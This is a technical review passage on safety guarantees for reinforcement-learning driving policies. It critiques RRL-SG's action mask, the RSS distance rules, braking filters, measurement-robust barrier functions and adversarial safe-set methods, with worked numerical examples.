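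A test on a real vehicle fits that explanation. Hunter, a small wheeled robot, drove across a space of 8 by 8 metres, and an attack on its observations began halfway. All the D3QN and SAC policies, four of the five PPO policies and one of the five OARL policies turned off course. The RRL-SG policies kept going straight. In the example for which He and colleagues give probabilities, the policy's probability of choosing to accelerate was practically 100% both before and during the attack. Because the space was empty, the test measured steadiness but not the ability to keep a distance.

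### Does the mask guarantee safety?

He and colleagues say the mask guarantees collision safety in both training and testing, although they leave theoretical guarantees to future research. The RSS proof does not apply to the mask because the proof depends on the proper response, which in the 2018 version, too, requires the car to start braking as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. RRL-SG's mask only forbids acceleration, so a policy can keep its speed and drive into a stationary car without breaking any of the four rules.

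The rule about the gap behind makes the problem worse because it can block braking in an emergency. Suppose three cars are travelling in line at 30 metres per second with gaps of 40 metres. The self-driving car is in the middle, with traffic in the lanes beside it. Both gaps are below 71 metres, so the mask blocks acceleration, braking and both lane changes. If the front car now brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the middle car keeps its speed, they collide after 3.2 seconds at a relative speed of 25 metres per second. Braking, which the mask blocks, might have led to a milder collision from behind instead.

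Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this conflict in 2017. Their RSS model makes the rear car responsible for the gap. They warn that if the front car also had to respond to a car approaching from behind, it could face contradictory demands to speed up and to brake.

As printed, the formula in RRL-SG could block braking when nothing behind is dangerous. *Vision Zero* replaces a negative distance with zero, but RRL-SG takes the absolute value. If the self-driving car is travelling at 35 metres per second and the car behind at 10, the values used above give −59 metres, which means any gap is safe. The absolute value turns this into a required gap of 59 metres, so the formula would block braking if the slower car were 50 metres behind. The code may not contain this mistake.

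Even when the mask permits braking and the policy chooses it, the car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared. If the formula uses a braking rate of 4, the car starts braking at a gap of 71 metres and is still travelling at about 20 metres per second when it reaches the front car, which has already stopped. If the formula uses 2, the required gap grows to 176 metres. The car could then stop in time, but only if the policy braked at once, which the mask does not require.

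A different mask could meet the conditions of the proof. It would allow only braking when the gap ahead is too short and ignore the gap behind, and the braking would have to be at least as strong as the formula assumes. The guarantee would then hold on a single lane, provided the measurements are correct and other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

Without a proof, the case for RRL-SG rests on its test record. He and colleagues tested each of the five policies on 100 drives per condition, or 500 per condition in total. The published averages support this count because they are all multiples of 0.02, as averages over 50 sets of ten drives would be. If a policy crashes with probability p per drive, the chance of no crash in n independent drives is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero collisions in 500 drives rule out only crash rates above 3/500 = 0.6% at the 95% confidence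 level.

A rate of 0.6% is one crash in 167 drives. Each drive lasts at most 200 seconds, or about 6 kilometres at RRL-SG's speed, so the result is compatible with a crash every 1,000 kilometres. Combining all six motorway conditions gives 3,000 drives and a limit of 0.1%, but that limit applies only to that mix of traffic. The other vehicles also follow a standard driver model that normally adjusts speed smoothly, so the tests probably included few of the sudden stops that the distance formula is meant to handle.

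The small number of training runs is another limitation. All five produced good policies, but a training procedure that produces a bad policy up to 45% of the time could plausibly give the same result.

### Requiring the car to brake

A filter that projects actions can turn a dangerous action into braking, which RRL-SG's mask cannot do. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter for emergencies at simulated intersections. A group of networks predicts the risk of a collision over the next few steps and how uncertain that prediction is. When both are low, a long-term policy drives under a limit on expected cost. Otherwise, a short-term policy takes over and the filter checks its steering and acceleration.

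For each nearby vehicle on a collision course, the filter calculates

required braking = (closing speed)² / ( 2 × (gap − smallest allowed gap) )

It then takes the highest of these values and, from the actions that brake at least that hard, picks the one closest to the proposed action. If a vehicle is 30 metres away, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the smallest allowed gap is 5 metres, the car must brake at 100/50 = 2 metres per second squared. A proposal to accelerate at 1 becomes braking at 2, and a proposal to brake at 3 stays the same.

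This formula assumes that the other vehicle will keep its present speed, whereas RSS allows for sudden braking. When two cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the filter requires no braking, however small the gap. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². After one second the gap is 16 metres and the closing speed is 8 m/s. If the minimum allowed gap is zero, the filter requires the rear car to brake at 2 m/s². If the front car keeps braking until it stops, however, the rear car must brake at 9.7 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The filter requires harder braking at later steps, but that may be too late to prevent a collision.

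*Vision Zero* describes the same weakness in emergency braking systems that wait until a collision is two seconds away. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second follows one travelling at 9.99, such a system would brake only when the gap had shrunk to 2 centimetres.

Brain-SAD was trained without an adversary. In its three intersection scenes, 1.3%, 2.4% and 2.9% of drives ended in a collision. These rates are not evidence that Brain-SAD is less safe than RRL-SG, because its scenes include vehicles that turn suddenly across the car's path, and Rong and colleagues calculated the rates from drives made during training.

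They also tested the short-term policy alone, a kind of ablation that is missing for RRL-SG. The filter enforces the braking requirement and keeps steering and acceleration within a fixed range.

| Short-term policy | Collisions, simplest scene | Collisions, scene with a sudden turn |
|---|---|---|
| Complete filter | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Without the braking requirement | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Without the requirement or the range | 13.3% | 18.0% |

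The complete filter removed about two thirds of the collisions, but most of that reduction came from the fixed range. The braking requirement accounted for 2.2 points in one scene and 1.3 in the other, and with 450 drives per figure, differences this small could be due to chance.

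## When sensors misjudge the distance or other drivers break the assumptions

A distance rule can allow a dangerous action if the measured gap or speed is wrong. With both cars at 30 m/s, the rule in the earlier example requires a gap of 79.1 metres. The attack on the 2022 lane-change policy could multiply readings by up to 1.2, which would make a gap of 66 metres look like 79.2, and the rule would let the rear car accelerate. If the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car responded exactly as the rule requires, they would still collide at about 10 m/s.

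Tests under attack therefore need to specify whether the rule receives the true measurements or the disturbed ones. He and colleagues define RRL-SG's action mask as a function of the state and explain that the agent receives a disturbed state under attack, but they don't specify whether the mask does too. If the mask received the true gaps, the absence of collisions is not evidence that it works when the gaps are wrong.

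If the mask used the disturbed gap readings, the result is more encouraging but still limited, because the attack targeted the policy's choices and not the mask. A false reading that makes a short gap look long could cause the mask to allow acceleration it would otherwise block, without changing the policy's choices.

IGCARL and the cooperating cars in CARLA calculate predicted risk from true observations, so their risk constraints were never applied to false ones. Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control*, criticize earlier safety checks for connected vehicles for assuming accurate inputs. In their own tests, both the policy and the controller that enforces safety receive disturbed positions and speeds.

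### Allowing for the worst true values

The repair is to require the distance that would be safe under the worst values consistent with the measurements. The minimum distance rises with the car's own speed and falls with the front car's speed, so the worst values lie at the ends of the error ranges:

measured gap − e_gap ≥ d_min( v + e_v, v_f − e_f )

Here e_gap, e_v and e_f are the largest possible errors in the gap and the two speeds. If each speed may be wrong by 1 m/s and both cars are measured at 30 m/s, the rear car could be travelling at 31 m/s and the front car at 29 m/s. The rear car would then cover 15.75 metres while reacting and 128 metres while braking, and the front car would stop after 52.6 metres. The required gap is therefore 91.2 metres, and a possible error of 2 metres in the measured gap raises it to 93.2 metres.

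The table also gives the traffic one lane could carry if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap. In the last row, the perturbation size is 0.05, with distances scaled by 200 metres and speeds by 35 m/s.

| Largest errors | Required measured gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 m | 1,290 |
| Front car's speed: 1 m/s | 82.8 m | 1,240 |
| Both speeds: 1 m/s | 91.2 m | 1,130 |
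| Both speeds: 1 m/s, gap: 2 m | 93.2 m | 1,110 |
| Both speeds: 1.75 m/s, gap: 10 m | 110.3 m | 940 |

Allowing for errors of 1 m/s in speed and 2 metres in distance reduces the lane's capacity by 14%. If the errors were ignored and all three were unfavourable at a measured gap of 79.1 metres, the worst case would end in a collision at 10.6 m/s.

Other drivers are also more likely to cut into longer gaps. A car that moves into the middle of a 93-metre gap leaves about 44 metres behind it. Suppose this car stays at 30 m/s and the car behind gives the RSS response, braking at 4 m/s² after half a second. The gap grows as the car behind slows. That car must slow to about 25.8 m/s before the gap is long enough for its speed if measurements are exact, or to about 24.2 m/s with the error margins.

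No margin of this kind helps if the software misses a vehicle altogether.

### Barriers that allow for measurement error

A barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, needs the same correction. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) require a single action that is safe for every true state consistent with the measurement.

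In the earlier barrier example, with both cars at 30 m/s and a margin of 10 metres, the car behind may accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s². But if each measured speed could be off by up to 1 m/s and the gap by up to 2 metres, the true margin could be −4.1 metres and the gap could be closing at 2 m/s. To be safe in every case these errors allow, the car behind must brake at 0.47 m/s² or harder.

Checking every possible state can be difficult, so Dean and colleagues use a simpler condition that is at least as strict:

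(estimated rate of change of h) − ε · (K₁ + K₂ · |u|) ≥ −ω · (estimated h)

Here h is the safety margin, u is the acceleration and ε bounds the total measurement error. K₁ and K₂ measure how quickly the other terms can change with the state. The errors above combine to ε = √(2² + 1² + 1²) = 2.45. Using the slopes at 30 m/s, K₁ is about 6 and K₂ is 0.25. The car must therefore brake at about 1.3 m/s², nearly three times as hard as the direct calculation requires.

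The theory also gives the largest error for which a safe action exists. In this example it is 33, because the theory doesn't limit how hard the car can brake. But an error of 10 would already require braking at 9.5 m/s², about as much as good tyres can manage on a dry road. Dean and colleagues note that designers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller break the condition at a heavy penalty when it cannot find a permitted action. The controller can then always act, but the original guarantee no longer holds.

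One test of the method used a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the Segway left the safe region under an ordinary barrier but stayed inside it under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that test's robust run, the Segway stayed safe even though the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2. The excess shows how uncertain a limit on a learned sensor's errors can be.

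A guarantee needs an error limit for each situation, whereas machine learning usually measures the average error. Dean and colleagues use a simplified limit of the form

error ≤ Lγ + σ / √n

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current situation, and L and σ are constants. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second term. Training data should therefore be densest where the controller can tolerate the least error, which for a car may include rare situations close to other vehicles.

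Later methods try to be less cautious. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most robust barrier conditions still assume the controller knows the true state, and proposes one that does not. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, warn that existing robust conditions can be overly cautious or leave no permitted action. Their method adjusts the condition's parameters as a tracked vehicle moves among obstacles. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes set-based methods, which look for an action that is safe over the whole range of possible states, as in the direct calculation above.

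*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) treats measurement errors as random and sets a margin in proportion to the resulting spread in h. In the distance example, if the limits of 2 metres and 1 m/s each represent two standard deviations and the errors are independent, a margin of two standard deviations of h is 9.3 metres, compared with 14.1 in the worst case. The smaller margin is reasonable for ordinary sensor noise, since all three errors are seldom large and unfavourable at once, but an adversary would choose that combination.

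Zhang and colleagues' method, Safe-RMM, applies a robust barrier to driving. A learned policy chooses a lane change or a throttle setting, and a controller turns the choice into steering and acceleration. Even under the worst error within a known limit, the controller must keep three kinds of vehicle outside an ellipse around the car: the one directly ahead, any in the lane the car is entering, and any merging into the car's lane. The policy trains without false readings, but a second network estimates the worst return they could cause. The reward also penalises choices for which the controller finds no permitted action.

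In one test in the CARLA simulator, two human-driven cars run a red light. A comparison method crashes because a false position makes the path look clear, while Safe-RMM avoids the collision. Zhang and colleagues report that Safe-RMM was the safest and most efficient of the methods they compared. They assume each car knows its own position and speed exactly. Their ellipse also grows only in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows faster. An ellipse that matched the RSS distance at 30 m/s would be about 25 metres too short at 40 m/s.

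### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Measurement error can also enter the policy's own choice of action. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a method that Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, develop further. A trained network estimates Q(s, a), the return that will follow action a in situation s. Instead of trusting the observation, the method chooses

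a* = the action that maximises [ minimum of Q(s, a) over every s within ε of the observation ]

Suppose the observation gives a left turn an estimated return of 18 and waiting a return of 12. If the other car may be ten metres closer than it appears, the turn's return could be as low as 5, while the return from waiting is still at least 11, so the method waits.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for most networks, so the method calculates a lower bound. It replaces the network with a linear function that never exceeds the network's output within the error range, because the minimum of a linear function is easy to find. For example, if the estimated return falls by at most 1.3 points for each metre of error, an error of ten metres can lower it by at most 13 points.

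The method also certifies a limit on how many points the choice could lose. If no action can be worth more than 20 in any situation within the error range, waiting loses at most 20 − 11 = 9 points compared with the best action in the true situation.

Everett and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a robot moves at 1 m/s and must avoid another moving agent, such as a pedestrian. When the robot prepared for larger errors in the other agent's position, it collided less often under both random noise and deliberate attacks. It also collided less often with an agent that sometimes steered towards it, because the robot kept a greater distance. But the average reward fell once the assumed error passed about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Its extreme caution led it into situations far from those it had trained on, where its estimates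 of Q were unreliable.

The certificate assumes that the network has learned Q correctly, and it covers the return, not the probability of a collision. In this experiment, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for failing to arrive. Ignoring discounting, an action that leads to the goal 80% of the time and to a collision 20% of the time has an expected return of 0.75. An action that succeeds 70% of the time and never causes a collision has an expected return of 0.70. The method could therefore correctly certify the first action as better by return, even though it is more dangerous.

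*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) instead certifies that false readings cannot change the chosen action. This works when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, but not when it outputs a continuous acceleration, because almost any disturbance changes that value slightly.

### Safe sets against an adversary

Another approach is to calculate the set of situations from which the car can stay safe whatever a bounded opponent does. For every situation in this set and every move the opponent can make, the car has an action that keeps it in the set, so a car that starts in the set and always takes such an action never leaves it.

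To find the largest such set, a program starts with every situation that is not already a failure. It then removes any situation in which some move by the opponent leaves the car with no action that keeps it in the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its speed stays constant within each second, and braking can lower its speed for the next second by up to 10 m/s. At 10 m/s and 5 metres from the obstacle, the car cannot avoid a crash, so the first round removes that situation. At 20 m/s and 25 metres away, after one second the car will be 5 metres away and still travelling at 10 m/s or more, so the second round removes that situation too. At 20 m/s and 30 metres away, the car can stop just in time.

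Worst-case reasoning gives a guarantee here because it checks only whether the car can stay in the safe set, so greater speed can't offset a crash. The calculation also covers every allowed move, whereas adversarial training covers only the moves that a search finds.

Liniger and van Gool (2020), in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model*, treat the road itself as the opponent. The road may bend in either direction at any moment, up to a maximum curvature κ_max, and the car must stay in its lane without exceeding a comfortable acceleration. A car pointing along the lane is safe if its speed is at most

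√( a_max · (1 − |d| · κ_max) / κ_max )

where d is its distance from the centre line and a_max is the acceleration limit. With a limit of 1.6 m/s², a car on the centre line may travel at 12.6 m/s if the sharpest possible bend has a radius of 100 metres, and at 40 m/s if the radius is 1,000 metres.

The proof is that, at such a speed, the car can always steer to match the bend. This keeps its speed and its position and direction in the lane unchanged, so it is still in the safe set when the next bend begins. The road must not bend more sharply than the car can steer, although the published theorem has this inequality reversed.

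The formula covers only cars that point exactly along the lane. To find a larger safe set, Liniger and van Gool divided the car's position, direction and speed into a grid of 1.1 million situations. The calculation took between 15 seconds and just over two minutes for each maximum curvature. But adding one other vehicle, described by three numbers with 100 possible values each, would make the grid a million times larger. A small neural network approximated the set with 99.3% accuracy, but it wrongly classified about 0.05% of the test situations as safe, so the formal guarantee was lost.

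A motion planner then used the safe sets and had to finish each two-second plan inside the set. It drove successfully on simulated city and country roads. On the country road, the version with the simple formula needed about a tenth as much computing time as planners that looked 14 seconds ahead. A planner that had to be able to stop within two seconds could travel at only 3.2 m/s.

The planner prepares for the sharpest bend on the map within 1.5 stopping distances of the end of its plan, because preparing for the sharpest bend anywhere on the route would also be too cautious, limiting the car to about 8 m/s. It averages this curvature with the previous estimate to avoid sudden changes, so it can underestimate a sharp bend that has just come into range. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the curvature, which the average does not always provide. The guarantee also depends on the model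 of how the car responds to steering, and it does not cover other traffic.

### When no action satisfies the rule

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) explain in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a barrier condition can permit actions until it is too late to stop if it covers only the next step and ignores the limits of the brakes. Suppose the condition allows the gap to a stationary vehicle to shrink by up to 10% every 0.1 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers 3 metres in that time, so the condition requires no braking until the gap is 30 metres, but the car needs 56 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s².

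A margin above the RSS distance avoids this problem because it already includes the stopping distance. Xu and colleagues solve it for several vehicles that may approach from different directions. Before each step, their filter does the following:

1. It predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked as hard as possible from now on while steering along its route.
2. It finds the smallest distance margin at any point until all the vehicles have stopped.
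3. It makes the same prediction for the case where the vehicles first carry out the policy's proposed actions and then brake.
4. If the proposed actions would reduce the smallest margin too much, the filter replaces them with the closest ones that would not.

If full braking was safe at the previous step, it still satisfies this condition, so the filter always has at least one permitted action. On recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 vehicles, policies with the filter had a median travel time 14% shorter than that of the human drivers. The policies had no collisions in 115 kilometres of driving, but that distance is far too short to compare their crash rate with that of humans.

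The proof assumes that every vehicle cooperates and shares its exact position and route without delay, and that no new vehicle appears in a position where a crash is already unavoidable. A human driver who cuts in can break both assumptions.

After a cut-in, a car may be unable to satisfy the distance rule immediately, but a crash may still be easy to avoid. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the cut-in leaves a gap of 44 metres. If the front car immediately brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind reacts after half a second, the car behind can avoid a collision by braking at 5.3 m/s². With a gap of less than 15 metres, even braking at 8 m/s² would not prevent a collision.

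This difference matters for the fallback, the action the car takes when it cannot satisfy the rule. RSS requires firm braking in both cases, while the UN lane-keeping regulation reserves harsh braking for emergencies. At 44 metres, a car with good brakes could slow gently and brake harder only if needed. Slowing gently gives up the original RSS guarantee until the gap is long enough again, but it reduces the risk of being hit from behind. At less than 15 metres, the car should brake firmly straight away.

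On slippery roads, the required gap depends on which cars lose grip. If ice limits only the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², the required gap is the 199 metres calculated earlier. If both cars are on ice and can brake only at 2 m/s², it is 30.5 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, ice raises the required gap from 135 to 256 metres. Planning an emergency stop therefore requires a cautious estimate of the available grip, just as the distance rule requires cautious estimates of speed.

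The front car may also brake harder than the rule assumes. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car that follows at 79.1 metres and brakes at the assumed 4 m/s² will hit it at about 9.5 m/s. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would prevent the collision. Even if the front car hits something and stops instantly, the car behind can avoid a collision by braking at 7.5 m/s². An emergency fallback should therefore brake as hard as the car can, not only at the rate the formula assumes. It must also always be available, unlike in RRL-SG, where a short gap behind can block braking.

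The car still has to choose an action when none is safe in the worst case. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) compares plans by their expected cost under a mixture of normal driving and behaviour likely to cause a collision. Suppose hostile behaviour has a weight of 10% and would cause a crash under either of two plans. If one plan also crashes in 5% of normal cases and the other in 1%, their overall crash rates are 14.5% and 10.9%. The mixture therefore ranks the second plan higher, whereas a worst-case comparison would rate them equally. This method does not guarantee safety, and its result depends on the chosen weight and on how well the model predicts other drivers.
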